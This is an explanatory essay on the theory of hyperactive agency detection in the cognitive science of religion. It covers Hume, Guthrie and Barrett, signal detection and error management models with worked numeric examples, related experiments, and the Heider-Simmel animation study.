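# Hyperactive agency detection and animism: do people see agents where a more accurate observer would not?

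## What is hyperactive agency detection, and what would count as a mistake about agents?

Hyperactive agency detection is a proposed tendency of people to perceive agents on slight evidence, and so to perceive many that are not there. An agent is a system that pursues goals and adjusts its behaviour to circumstances to reach them, such as a person looking for water or a tiger hunting prey. Agency detection is the judgement, from what someone sees or hears, that an agent is present or has caused an event. The proposal comes from the cognitive science of religion, which explains religious belief by the ordinary workings of the mind, and most discussion of it concerns ghosts, spirits and gods. If the tendency exists, it would also affect how people interpret shadows in alleys and creaks on the stairs.

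The usual illustration is a rustle in the grass, which may be the wind or a predator. Running from the wind wastes a little energy, while ignoring a predator can be fatal. Proponents argue that, over many generations, people who fled readily left more descendants than people who waited to be sure, and that their descendants still have this tendency. They extend this to religion, arguing that a mind so ready to find agents behind noises and accidents will also find invisible ones.

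Someone could accept that people see too many agents but doubt that this tendency evolved because of predators, or that it led to belief in gods. The theory has less evidence behind it than its fame suggests. Andersen (2017) wrote, some 35 years after the idea first appeared, that experiments had so far failed to support it, and Willard and Russell-Wilks (2025), in *Belief as explanation*, still found several strong critiques and no supportive evidence. The theory's originators made different claims, so it helps to know what each claimed before weighing the experiments.

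### From Hume to Guthrie

The Scottish philosopher David Hume made this observation in *The Natural History of Religion* (1757), long before the evolutionary argument. He started from how little people know about what governs their lives. Health and sickness, plenty and want come from causes that nobody can see, and people think about those causes constantly because they depend on them. Anyone able to take nature apart would find only small parts of matter working with regularity. Most people cannot do that, so they imagine these causes as being like what they know best, themselves. "We find human faces in the moon, armies in the clouds", Hume wrote, and people credit whatever hurts or pleases them with malice or good will unless experience and reflection correct them. Even philosophers, he noted, had credited lifeless matter with a horror of the vacuum.

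Hume also thought that ignorance and worry strengthen the habit. He considered gamblers and sailors, whose fortunes depend on accident, the most superstitious people, and he thought misfortune drove far more people to pray than success did. He called the habit universal but did not explain why human nature contains it.

The American anthropologist Stewart Guthrie supplied a reason. While writing about a modern Japanese religious movement, he noticed that it resembled other religions mainly in its picture of a humanlike world. He sketched a general theory in a 1980 article, "A Cognitive Theory of Religion", and developed it in *Faces in the Clouds* (Guthrie 1993). His profile at The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, describes the theory as a combination of Hume, Darwinian natural selection and Pascal's wager.

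Guthrie argues that what we perceive is ambiguous. A tickle on the ankle may come from a spider or a loose thread, and a bright spot in the sky may be an aircraft or a reflection in the windscreen. Seeing therefore always means choosing among possible causes without being certain of any. Guthrie calls that choice a bet, and he thinks the best bet is on whichever possibility would matter most if it were true. For people, that is usually another person, and after that some other living thing. So people try the most significant interpretation first and move to a less significant one when it fails. In his example, a hiker does better to mistake a boulder for a bear than the reverse.

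Guthrie draws on Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, who argued that a person should try to believe in God even if God's existence is unlikely, because the possible prize is enormous and the stake small. Guthrie uses the same reasoning about stakes, but the bets he describes are involuntary and mostly unconscious. He thinks other animals make them too, as when horses shy at blowing paper and cats pounce on leaves. Knowing about the habit does not stop it. On the evening his publisher accepted the manuscript, Guthrie went out to celebrate in a downpour, and a horizontal shower struck him on the legs as he rounded a corner. His first reaction was that this was unfair. Then he saw that the water came from a lawn sprinkler.

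The betting account competes with two older ones. The first is that people see life and humanity around them because they find it comforting. Guthrie answers that much of what they see frightens them, as when they take a noise at night for a burglar. The second, which is close to Hume's, is that people use what they know well, themselves, to explain what they know badly. Guthrie thinks this is partly true but doubts that anyone's self-knowledge is reliable enough to support the explanation.

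Guthrie was concerned with life and humanlikeness rather than agency as such. He uses "animism" for attributing life to lifeless things and "anthropomorphism" for attributing human characteristics to nonhuman things. To say that a car purrs like a kitten is to animate it, to talk to a pet turtle is to anthropomorphise it, and to talk to the car is to do both. He counts only apparent instances of humanity that turned out to be illusory as anthropomorphism, and he calls animism "by definition mistaken", so on his definitions animism cannot turn out to be correct. Anthropologists more often use "animism" to mean treating some animals, plants, objects or natural forces as persons or as having spirits, which may not be an error.

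### A detector, and then a mind

The psychologist Justin Barrett named the idea and proposed a mental mechanism behind the strategy. He discussed it in a review article, *Exploring the natural foundations of religion* (Barrett, 2000), and developed it further in a 2004 book, *Why Would Anyone Believe in God?* He and others in the field describe the mind as a set of "mental tools", each handling one kind of problem. One tool leads people to expect that solid objects will not pass through each other. Another, theory of mind, leads them to explain what others do by their beliefs and desires. The hyperactive agency detection device, or HADD, is the tool that detects agents.

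Agency detection is easily triggered. Barrett (2007), in *Cognitive Science of Religion*, notes that it does not require a human shape. He reads experiments with infants as evidence that it operates within the first five months of life, when they treat coloured disks as agents if the disks move by themselves and seem to move with a purpose.

HADD detects only that some agent is present or has done something. People then use theory of mind to infer what the agent wants, knows and feels. Both steps happen without reflection, and a person may later accept or reject the result. In Guthrie's account, people interpret something as humanlike immediately, whereas in Barrett's they do so in two steps, and the detector can be triggered without any particular person or creature in view.

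The blogger Godfrey (2020), in *Gods*, describes a chapter in which Barrett illustrates HADD with a visitor to a castle that is said to be haunted. Just as the visitor scoffs at the idea of ghosts, a decorative sword falls and nearly takes off an arm. Swords do not move by themselves, and the timing makes the fall seem like a response. HADD registers agency, but the sword is not a plausible agent, so the visitor has the immediate impression that something unseen moved it. The visitor already knows the ghost story and connects the impression to it.

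The visitor to that castle has detected agency in an event and then looked for the agent responsible, whereas a hiker who detects a bear has detected the agent itself. Barrett's small change of wording matters for this reason. His early phrase was "hyperactive agent detection device", but by 2007 he was writing of *agency*, and often used "hypersensitive" in place of "hyperactive". A detector of agents responds to things that look or move like creatures, while a detector of agency can also respond to an accident, an illness, or a pattern flattened into a field of wheat, with the supposed agent long gone. Claiming that people have a detector of agency is therefore a much bigger claim. Godfrey objects to Barrett's term for such leavings, "traces", because a trace must have been left by somebody, so using the word assumes what the detector is supposed to find out.

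In Barrett's account, the detector's sensitivity varies with circumstances. A person crossing a wooded park at dusk is more likely to perceive a mugger than the same person at nine in the morning. Worshippers who expect a ritual to make a god act will look for signs that the god has acted, and Barrett speculates that the music and finery of big rituals make the detector still more sensitive by exciting everyone present.

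The Religious Studies Project, introducing an interview with Guthrie, describes HADD as a concept built from his theory, though Guthrie himself distinguishes the two. For *The places of agency detection and predictive processing in the ontogenesis of religious belief*, Atkinson (2023) corresponded with Barrett and with Robert McCauley and Tom Lawson, two founders of the field, and concluded that the idea had no single author, although Barrett led its development and defended it. Atkinson also finds HADD compatible with predictive processing, the theory that the brain perceives by guessing at its input and correcting the guess. If so, the word "device" may suggest more specialized machinery than the theory needs, and Guthrie's talk of bets was more accurate.

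### How gods begin and how they last

Atkinson's more substantial complaint is that writers describe HADD's part in the evolution of religion from two perspectives that may conflict, and cause confusion when they don't keep the two apart. Much of the confusion in the wider literature concerns how religious belief begins and how it persists. Andersen reports that researchers credit over-detection with both the "generation and maintenance" of religious belief, but these are separate effects.

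The theory can explain how belief in gods began only if false alarms produce the idea of a spirit in someone who did not already have it. Explaining how belief lasts requires much less, because the idea can come from anywhere, such as a grandmother, as long as false alarms make it more convincing or more worth repeating.

Barrett's example of a wood fits the more modest role for HADD. One person has heard that forest spirits live there, and something ambiguous happens as he walks through. A second has the same experience, can't explain it, and forgets about it until somebody mentions the spirits. A third has heard about the spirits and walks through without incident. Barrett expects the first two to be more likely to believe than the third. All three hear about the spirits from other people. According to Godfrey's account of the chapter, Barrett allows that HADD may rarely produce specific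 beliefs in ghosts or gods by itself, and so may not be their source, but insists that it helps to spread and sustain them.

The anthropologists Scott Atran and Pascal Boyer doubted that HADD was central to belief in gods, because people override its alarms so easily. They hear a bump in the night, decide that it was the wind and go back to sleep. It is unclear what would make them take the same bump for a ghost on another night, or whether people often have experiences that they take for the direct presence of a god. Barrett concedes that these are reasons to doubt that HADD is a sufficient explanation, but he holds that it may still prompt belief in a new god or strengthen belief in an old one, "even if only rarely".

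The concession makes the theory harder to refute and changes what would test it. If over-detection starts beliefs, false alarms should lead people with no tradition of spirits to believe in them, which is nearly impossible to observe now. If it sustains beliefs, then among people who have all heard of the forest spirits, those who have had an odd experience in the forest should believe more firmly. A survey could test this, but the result would be hard to interpret, because believers may also be quicker to find an experience odd or to remember it. Both versions require that people have the false alarms in the first place.

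### Presence, boundary and mind

An observer can be wrong about an agent in more than one way, and whether a perception is a false alarm depends on which mistake the observer made.

The simplest mistake about agents is to be wrong about whether one is present. A hiker might mistake a boulder for a bear, as Guthrie's runner mistakes a distant fire hydrant for a dog. The hiker might also miss an agent that is there, by taking a bear for a boulder or failing to notice a snake.

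An observer can also be right that an agent is there but wrong about its boundary, the line between the agent and its surroundings. A child at a puppet show sees an agent on the stage, but that agent includes the person holding the strings, and the puppet alone has no goals. A beekeeper may treat either each bee or the whole colony as the thing with goals, and that choice affects what they expect when a bee dies stinging an intruder.

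Mind attribution means ascribing beliefs, desires or feelings to something. It is a further step after detection, and people can get it wrong even when they have detected an agent correctly. A man who explains his troubles to a pet turtle is right that the turtle is there and about where its body ends, but if he thinks it sympathises, he is probably overestimating its mind. People can also make the opposite error, recognising that an animal is an agent but underestimating what it feels.

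Guthrie's example of his wet legs combines two errors about agents. He briefly treated the rain as something that could be unfair, though rain is not an agent. The water actually came from a sprinkler, and he had not thought of the person who put it there for a purpose and presumably bore him no grudge.

The theory of hyperactive detection is about whether an agent is present. The tiger argument works because there are only two answers, tiger or no tiger, and one wrong answer is far more dangerous than the other. That reasoning doesn't extend to the boundaries of agents. A person deciding whether one wolf is hunting her or the whole pack has many places to draw the line, and "better safe than sorry" does not pick one. The theory has slightly more bearing on minds. In Barrett's version, whatever the detector registers goes on to theory of mind, so people soon attribute wishes to an imaginary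 agent, but the model gives no reason to think that they are wrong about the wishes of real agents. Evidence that people talk to their cars, or that children are fond of their robots, can therefore be evidence about mind attribution without being evidence about the detector. Writers on the subject fairly often confuse the two.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Psychologists have a standard way to count mistakes about whether an agent is present. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, sorts answers into four kinds. A hit is reporting an agent that is there, and a miss is failing to report one that is there. A false alarm is reporting an agent when there is none, and a correct rejection is correctly reporting that there is none.

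In an invented example, three people each hear 200 rustles, 100 made by animals and 100 by wind, and say "animal" or "wind" after each one.

| Listener | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 69 | 31 | 31 | 69 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Jumpy | 84 | 16 | 50 | 50 | 0.99 | −0.50 |
| Hard of hearing | 69 | 31 | 50 | 50 | 0.50 | −0.25 |

The last two columns show sensitivity and response bias, which a count of errors mixes together. Sensitivity (d′, pronounced "d-prime") measures how well a listener tells animals from wind. Response bias (c) measures how far the listener leans towards one answer when the sound is unclear, and it is negative for "animal" and positive for "wind". In the underlying model, every rustle gives the listener some amount of evidence for an animal. The amounts from animal rustles and wind rustles form two overlapping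 bell curves, with a higher average for animals. The distance between the peaks is d′, and c is how far the listener's threshold for saying "animal" lies from the midpoint between them.

To compute them, take H, the share of animals that the listener reported, and F, the share of gusts that the listener took for animals. The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is 0.99 and z(0.31) is −0.50. Then:

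d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

For the jumpy listener, d′ = 0.99 − 0 = 0.99 and c = −½ (0.99 + 0) = −0.50. The steady listener has the same d′, so the two hear equally well, but the jumpy one says "animal" more readily. The hard-of-hearing listener raises as many false alarms as the jumpy one, 50, but has half the bias, because much of the error comes from poor hearing. An experiment that counts only false alarms cannot distinguish the jumpy listener from the hard-of-hearing one, and the theory predicts only a bias like the jumpy listener's.

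Barrett's change from "hyperactive" to "hypersensitive" causes a problem, because in signal detection terms a hypersensitive detector should have a high d′ and so make few mistakes for the amount of evidence it gets. Barrett defends the word by pointing out how little information the device needs. But someone who detects agents on little evidence and is usually right is a good observer, and the theory requires that people are often wrong.

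Nor does a c of zero mean that a listener is as accurate as possible. With animals behind half the rustles, the steady listener makes 62 mistakes in 200 and the jumpy one 66, which is hardly a difference. Now let animals make only 10 of the 200, and keep each listener's rates the same. The steady listener still makes about 62 mistakes, nearly all of them false alarms, and the jumpy one about 97. A person who said "wind" every single time would make ten. In general, if animals cause a share p of the rustles, the bias that gives the fewest mistakes is

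c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

which is zero when p is one half, nearly 3 when p is 0.05 and d′ is 0.99, and negative when animals cause most of the rustles. So a leaning towards "animal" is excessive, by the standard of accuracy, only in relation to how common animals are. Nobody has that figure for the grass in which human ancestors walked.

Someone who always says "wind" is also unprepared for ten animals, some of which may be tigers. Error management theory holds that selection favours whichever error was less harmful in the ancestral past, even if errors become more frequent as a result.

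### Who decides that it was only the wind?

Scoring the listeners requires knowing which rustles were animals. The writer of an invented example can stipulate this, and an experimenter who plays the recordings knows it too, but outside the laboratory it can be the hardest thing to find out. Barrett recognizes this problem in the case he cares most about, the detection of spirits, ghosts and gods. Calling such a detection a false positive is a metaphysical commitment, and a psychologist has no recording to check it against.

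It can be difficult to decide what counts as a mistake about agents even when no gods are involved. Godfrey reproduces Brian Scholl and Patrice Tremoulet's description of a film, one of the displays psychologists use, in which two small squares move around. Square A heads for square B. Whenever A gets near, B darts off in a random direction and stops, and A turns to head for B's new position. Viewers see a chase in which A is alive and wants to catch B. Are they mistaken to see it this way?

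One answer treats agency as a fact about the system. If the film is a recording, A's path is fixed, and moving B would not change it. If a program is moving the squares live and steers A towards B's position at each moment, A will follow B wherever anyone puts it. Because A's behaviour adjusts to reach a goal, the viewers are right, at least in a minimal sense, to see an agent. They may still have its boundary wrong, because the square is a patch of light and the computer does the steering. On this view, a person could find out whether there is an agent by moving B and watching what happens, but somebody has to decide how much adjustment is enough. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees even with a window open. Those who find it absurd to call a thermostat an agent need a stricter definition, and there are several.

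Under the other answer, whether a viewer is mistaken depends on how useful the description is to them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the term "intentional stance" for predicting a thing by treating it as having beliefs and desires. A viewer who takes this stance towards square A will predict its next turn correctly, whether watching the recording or the live program. If successful prediction is the standard, neither viewer has made a mistake. But that standard is too weak, because a person who says that a stone wants to lie still will also be right every time and has gained nothing. The stance must also predict better than the other methods available to the observer, so whether it is a mistake depends on who is observing. The viewer needs to treat the square as wanting things to predict its turns, but the engineer can use the code instead.

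Guthrie's hiker doesn't gain this kind of usefulness either. Treating every dark shape as a bear may be an excellent policy even if it is a poor way of predicting what dark shapes will do. Guthrie uses both standards in his book. He quotes with approval a writer for whom seeing something as a cave implies knowing how to go on in relation to it, which is a test of usefulness, but he counts animism as mistaken by definition, which is a test of fact. He adds that people can typically tell the living from the lifeless only in hindsight. The hiker gets that hindsight in a minute or two by walking up to the boulder, but a person who has felt something watching in the forest has no object to check in this way.

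## Do unequal costs of error favour false beliefs, or only cautious action?

Error management theory can be used to calculate how easily a noise in the grass should alarm a listener. The psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss introduced the theory in 2000 to explain why men tend to overestimate women's sexual interest in them. They argued that a missed chance to reproduce was worse for ancestral men than a rebuff. Haselton and Nettle, in *The Paranoid Optimist*, extended the argument to snakes, approaching sounds and people's optimism about their own futures.

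Proponents often compare human judgement to a smoke alarm. Manufacturers make alarms so sensitive that burnt toast sets them off, because many false alarms do less harm than one missed fire. But a smoke alarm has no beliefs, and writers on religion use HADD to explain beliefs. Someone who runs from every rustle may wrongly believe that tigers are everywhere, or may think that they are rare and run as a precaution.

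### The price of a rustle

Suppose a predator causes one rustle in 100 and the wind causes the rest. Running from the wind is a loss of 1 unit, in energy or feeding time, and ignoring a predator is a loss of 200. (All these numbers are invented.) Each loss measures how much worse off the listener is than if they had chosen correctly, so running from a real predator and ignoring the wind both count as zero.

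If the listener thinks that a predator is there with probability p, running costs (1 − p) × 1 on average and staying costs p × 200. Running is cheaper when

200p > 1 − p, that is, when p > 1/201

or just under half of one per cent. A listener who can tell nothing from the sound still knows that p is 1/100, about twice the threshold, and should run. Always running costs 0.99 per rustle on average, and never running costs 2. The person who always runs is wrong 99 times in 100 and still does better.

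Listeners who can partly tell predators from wind do better still. Let their sensitivity, d′, be 1. Before the sound, the odds of a predator are 1 to 99, and running pays once they are better than 1 to 200. So a listener should run unless the wind is more than about twice as likely as a predator to have made that particular sound. In the model with two bell curves, this puts the best threshold at

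c = ln[(1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)] / d′ = ln(99/200) = −0.70

This is the formula for making the fewest mistakes, with the ratio of the two costs added. Three listeners with equally good hearing can use it differently. The Survivor wants the lowest cost and sets c at −0.7. The Labeller wants to name the cause correctly as often as possible, whatever the mistakes cost, and sets c at ln 99, or about 4.6. At that threshold, the Labeller recognises only about one predator in 47,000.

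The Forecaster gives a probability instead of a label, and is calibrated, so 1% of the rustles it gives a 1% chance of being a predator are predators. A sound that wind and predators make equally often leaves its estimate at 1%. A typical gust lowers the estimate to 0.6%, and a typical predator raises it to 1.6%. All three estimates are above the threshold for running, 1/201 (about 0.5%), so the Forecaster runs each time while thinking the sound is almost certainly the wind.

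Here is how they fare over 10,000 rustles, 100 of them from predators, if the Labeller runs only after deciding "predator".

| Listener | Predators escaped | Predators ignored | Needless flights | Cost per rustle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always runs | 100 | 0 | 9,900 | 0.99 |
| Never runs | 0 | 100 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Survivor | 89 | 11 | 5,747 | 0.80 |
| Labeller | 0 | 100 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Forecaster | 89 | 11 | 5,747 | 0.80 |

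The Survivor makes the wrong choice at 58% of rustles, worse than tossing a coin, but nobody with the same hearing could have a lower average cost. The Labeller is right 99% of the time but does no better than someone who is deaf. The Forecaster runs at the same rustles as the Survivor without ever holding a false belief, so caution doesn't require false beliefs.

A false belief could produce the same behaviour. To match the Forecaster, a listener who runs only when a predator seems more likely than not would have to start out believing that predators cause 67% of rustles, when the true figure is 1%. If this listener then also learned to weigh costs, they would count the danger twice and run from almost every rustle, and their average cost would rise from 0.80 to 0.99. An exaggerated belief therefore helps only someone who does not weigh costs when deciding what to do.

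Unequal costs do not always favour jumpiness, either. If ignoring a predator cost 50 instead of 200, the best c would be ln(99/50), or +0.68, and the best listener would lean towards "wind". Haselton and Nettle make the same point about snakes that are rare and not very dangerous. The tiger argument therefore works only if the danger of tigers outweighs their rarity, and the ancestral cost of a miss is as uncertain as the number of tigers.

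### What is left for the theory to explain

In *The Subtleties of Error Management* (2010), the psychologist Ryan McKay and the economist Charles Efferson made this argument against error management theory as its proponents had stated it. They distinguish biased behaviour from biased belief. Behaviour is biased if a person makes one kind of mistake more often than the other, whereas belief is biased if it departs systematically from Bayes's rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. In their example, the actor George Clooney is in a bar and knows that exactly 2% of women would welcome his advances. If a 1% chance is enough to make an approach worth the risk of a slap, he will approach every woman he meets and be wrong 98% of the time, even though his belief is accurate.

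They show that a person should act once the probability that action is needed exceeds 1/(1 + z), where z is the cost of wrongly failing to act divided by the cost of acting needlessly. This threshold drops fastest at first. It is 50% when the costs are equal, 9% when z is 10, and about 0.5% when z is 200. So a modest inequality in costs is enough to make a person with accurate beliefs look reckless or paranoid.

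Haselton and Nettle, however, define adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". Under that definition, the Forecaster, who runs while thinking that there is probably nothing there, has adopted the belief that there is a predator. In their example, one long thin object in ten is a snake, and ignoring a snake is about 50 times as bad as dodging a stick. They correctly conclude that an animal should treat the object as a snake even if it looks five times more like a stick, but a calibrated animal would do so too.

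If error management theory claims only that selection favours the less harmful mistake, McKay and Efferson argue, it follows from expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in 1944. On that theory, a rational person weights the value of each outcome by its probability and picks the action with the highest total. McKay and Efferson think error management theory adds something new only if it claims that people's beliefs are distorted, and that the distortion was useful because it made them behave cautiously. All else being equal, nobody can do better than to believe what the evidence supports and then act on it, taking into account the harm each mistake would do. The claim about distorted beliefs therefore also requires that something prevented selection from producing people who do this.

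An observer cannot tell from behaviour alone which distortion produced it. A man who runs from predators too often may overestimate how common they are, fear a mauling more than he should, or wrongly believe that he is in a place where mistakes are fatal. He could even underestimate the number of predators, if his excessive fear more than made up for it. McKay and Efferson's model has a separate quantity for each of these factors, and infinitely many combinations produce the same amount of running. McKay and Efferson add that people cough far more than they need to, because coughing does much less harm than disease, and no one explains this by saying that the body has a false belief.

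In 2009 Andreas Wilke and Clark Barrett (not the Barrett of HADD) had people guess whether the next event in a sequence would be a hit, such as finding fruit, or a miss. The sequences were as random as coin tosses and every correct guess paid the same, yet people guessed as though hits came in streaks. Their guesses don't establish that they held a false belief. As McKay and Efferson point out, every way of guessing a coin toss earns the same on average, so someone who knew that the sequence was random would have lost nothing by guessing streaks. To show a bias in belief, an experimenter must make accurate and distorted beliefs lead to different choices, and this also applies to laboratory tests of agency detection.

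### How a false belief might evolve anyway

The Forecaster has to estimate a probability, know two costs and compare them before the tiger arrives. A simpler animal could just run whenever it heard a certain kind of sound. In *The evolution of error*, Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues defend evolved biases on similar grounds. They argue that people can rarely keep track of how often each mistake happens or what it costs, and may not notice their mistakes at all. A built-in bias might use less energy, work faster or be easier to build from existing parts of the brain. Selection might also be unable to replace it, if every step towards a better design made the animal worse off for a while.

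These are good reasons to expect some shortcut, but they don't show that the shortcut involves a belief. Running at the first sign of a tiger saves time whether or not the runner believes a tiger is there. Johnson and colleagues also cite Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's conclusion that people are not Bayesian at all, but people can depart from Bayes's rule in any direction, including towards underestimating danger.

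Experiments on hearing give better evidence of a real distortion. In John Neuhoff's experiments, speakers moved along cables while people listened. Listeners judged that sounds growing louder were moving faster than matched sounds growing quieter, and that they were nearer when the distance was the same. McKay and Efferson say that it would be better to judge the arrival time correctly and get out of the way early. If some limit rules out a correct estimate, though, it is safer to err on the early side. The listeners' judgement is wrong here, not only their behaviour. But something was making the sound, so the experiments support the claim that people exaggerate features of real things, and they give no direct support to the claim that people perceive agents that aren't there.

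The tiger argument requires only that HADD startle people briefly. Atran and Boyer's sleeper, who hears a bump and then decides that it was the wind, has such a reflex. To contribute to belief in spirits, the alarm must also affect what people think after the danger has passed, and the risk of being eaten doesn't explain why it would.

People who run also don't find out what made the noise. Suppose a listener wrongly believes that predators cause one rustle in ten, but otherwise reasons like the Forecaster. This listener runs from all but about one in 200 gusts, so the mistake can last for years. A listener who thinks that predators cause only one rustle in 1,000 ignores 87% of rustles and soon learns better or dies. If people start out with various wrong estimates, the estimates that persist will tend to be too high, even though selection never favoured false beliefs as such.

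Judging by the numbers, this seems to me the most natural way for over-detection to persist, but it depends on having no other way to check.

A listener who flees a noise can later check whether it was a tiger by looking back from a tree, finding tracks the next morning or asking a companion who stayed. These checks work badly for anything that leaves no tracks.

Limited memory or attention could also produce errors. The biologists Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko treat superstition as a mistake about cause and effect, and ask when selection would favour responding to one event as though it brought about another. Suppose that the response costs k every time and gains b if the second event really follows, which happens with probability p. Responding pays on average when

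p × b > k

With b at 200 and k at 1, the listener should run if p is above 1/200. The threshold was 1/201 before because running from a real predator carried no penalty. This is why the animal in *The evolution of superstitious and superstition-like behaviour* (Foster and Kokko, 2008) gains by responding even though it responds mostly to nothing, much as the Survivor does.

Their extension to several events goes further. Say that the listener hears rustling both in the grass, where a predator causes one rustle in 100, and in the treetops, where predators never go. A listener who can keep the two apart runs only from the grass. One who can't must treat them alike, and running from both pays when

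b × (f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + …) > k

where each f is the share of all sounds that come from one source and each p is the chance that a sound from that source means a predator. In this case running pays if more than half of the sounds come from the grass. If 60% do, the listener runs from the treetops as well, and makes 40 pointless flights in every 100 sounds. Selection will keep the listener this way as long as telling the sounds apart would cost more than 0.4 per sound.

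This listener is wrong about rustles in treetops, and may stay wrong indefinitely, but their beliefs can still be calibrated. They give every rustle a 0.6% chance of being a predator, and 0.6% of all rustles are. The mistake comes from poor sensitivity, like that of someone hard of hearing, not from a leaning towards agents. Foster and Kokko's model, like Haselton and Nettle's definition, is about behaviour. The psychologist Bruce Hood complained in The Independent that the model "says nothing about the psychology of superstitious belief".

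Finally, people may have inherited dispositions that suited dangers which have since disappeared. Where no predators are left, a listener who keeps c at −0.7 loses 0.58 per rustle and gains nothing. If the listener inherited a fear, their beliefs may still be accurate, as with people who know that a grass snake is harmless and jump anyway. If they inherited the belief that one rustle in 100 is a predator, that belief is now false. But it became false because the predators disappeared, and this would have happened even if the two mistakes had always been equally harmful.

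Fox (2024), in *Error management theory and the ability to bias belief and doubt*, doubts that people inherit biased beliefs of this sort. Fox accepts that some distortions of the senses may be inherited, such as the impression that an approaching spider is moving faster than a rubber ball. But where the senses can't settle a matter, Fox thinks people learn from experience and from others how much evidence to demand. Haselton and Buss attributed women's doubts about whether men will commit to them to an evolved bias, but studies Fox cites did not find this bias in women past menopause or in women keen on a committed relationship.

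The examples fit learning, but an inherited bias could also depend on age and circumstances, and Fox often argues only that somebody could plausibly have learned a bias, without showing that they did. If Fox is right, people could inherit a tendency to startle at a rustle but would learn the conviction that an unseen agent sent an illness, so the danger from tigers would explain little about belief in gods.

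### Guessing red or blue

In *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020) tested the effects of present costs and evolved bias separately. They began with a model of people who see something long and dark on a forest path. Each person gets a private signal, "snake" or "stick", and thinks that such signals are right with probability q. A bias makes sticks give the "stick" signal less often than people think, with probability q − α. People also learn from the choices they see others make.

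When the object is a stick, the model's average belief moves towards "snake" only if the current probability of a snake is below α/(2q − 1). With q at 0.6 and α at 0.2, that limit is 1, so belief always moves towards "snake". With q at 0.9 and the same bias, it does so only while the probability of a snake is under 0.25. Above that, belief moves towards the truth despite the bias, though it never quite reaches it. A mild bias therefore causes limited error among people who keep getting informative signals. But everyone in the model gets a signal whatever they do, so it leaves out people who run away and never learn what they ran from.

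For the experiment, 670 people came to a laboratory at the University of Zurich in 20 sessions. In each round a monitor rolled a die out of sight but within earshot of the others. A 1 or 2 made the state "red" and anything else made it "blue", so blue was twice as likely. Each of the others, usually 34 people, saw a private signal that was right 60% of the time and then guessed the colour in turn. The researchers varied three things, which gave eight versions of the task:

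- A wrong guess cost the same in both states, or twice as much when the state was red.
- The instructions described gains and losses in the red state neutrally ("Your income rises"), or as the acts of somebody ("We will reward you", "We will punish you").
- People could see the guesses made before theirs, or could not.

The wording was meant to trigger hyperactive agency detection by suggesting that an unseen agent was behind the red state. If it worked, people should have guessed red more often, even though the wording did not change the odds or the money.

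Unequal costs raised the share of red guesses from 16.9% to 58.8%, while the wording had no detectable effect. Someone who relied on their own signal and maximised their average winnings would never guess red when costs were equal, and would guess red about 47% of the time when costs were unequal. People guessed red more often than that in both cases, so they did not calculate perfectly, but the result gives no reason to attribute their guesses to belief in an agent.

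However, the experiment is weak evidence against HADD. The participants had heard the die and knew that it decided the colour, so a change of verb was unlikely to make them suspect an agent. Efferson and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may have failed to trigger a bias that people do have, or triggered it too weakly to measure. The experiment is much better evidence that ordinary costs can produce many mistakes on their own.

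Seeing other people's guesses also influenced people, but only when costs were unequal. With equal costs, nearly everyone guessed blue. With unequal costs, the larger penalty for missing red offset the greater likelihood of blue, so early guesses could tip a whole group towards either colour, and some groups settled on the wrong one. A group can therefore share a mistake for reasons unrelated to an evolved bias, so a tradition of belief in spirits may not be the result of one.

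### Would a false belief have to help?

In *The Evolution of Misbelief*, McKay and Dennett (2009) ask more generally whether evolution has favoured any beliefs because they were false. They define a belief as a state in which an organism endorses something as actually the case, so careful behaviour that commits the person to no belief doesn't count. The false belief must come from a mind that is working normally, which excludes delusions, and must have been useful regularly, which excludes lucky errors. It must also help in itself, and not just be a by-product of a useful system that sometimes gets things wrong.

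McKay and Dennett use the example of a car mirror that makes other vehicles look farther away than they are. Drivers accept the distortion for the wider view, but the distortion itself does not help them. Of the candidates McKay and Dennett examine, only "positive illusions" qualify as false beliefs that help because they are false. These are people's inflated views of their own abilities, their control over events and their prospects. Overrating your chances can make you try harder, so the error itself contributes to the benefit.

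Mistaking the wind for a tiger fails these criteria. The Forecaster gets the same protection from a policy of running, without believing anything false. Even in an animal that can run only if it believes there is a tiger, the belief helps when there is a tiger and does some harm when there isn't. The false alarms are a harmful side effect of the system, like the mirror's distortion.

Belief in gods might also be useful in itself, whether or not it is true. Dominic Johnson argued in 2009 that people who think supernatural agents are watching and may punish them could avoid the harm that comes from breaking social rules. But the belief would be just as useful to someone who learned it from family and never mistook a noise for an agent, so the argument doesn't support the claim that people have an agency detector prone to false alarms.

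## Which cues make people see an agent?

A rustle is a poor cue for an agent because wind and predators can sound alike. To study what makes people see an agent, psychologists usually show them moving shapes, because they can then add or remove one cue at a time. Writers on HADD often cite these experiments as evidence that people see too many agents, but someone who sees an agent in a display built to look like one may not be making a mistake.

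### The film of 1944

The most famous display is a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a door in it. Heider and Simmel made it by cutting the figures from cardboard, laying them on glass and photographing them frame by frame, shifting them a little each time (*An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, 1944).

In Heider and Simmel's film, the large triangle fights the small one and wins, while the disc goes into the rectangle. The large triangle follows the disc in and chases it. The small triangle opens the door, the disc gets out, and they shut the large triangle inside. It escapes, chases them twice round the rectangle, loses them and breaks the walls. Heider and Simmel used words like these because a purely geometrical description "would be too complicated and too difficult to understand".

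They showed the film twice to each of three groups of women undergraduates. They asked the 34 women in one group simply to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometric terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The other 33 described living beings, mostly people, though two women saw birds. Nineteen told a connected story. In a typical one, a man plans to meet a girl, who turns up with another man.

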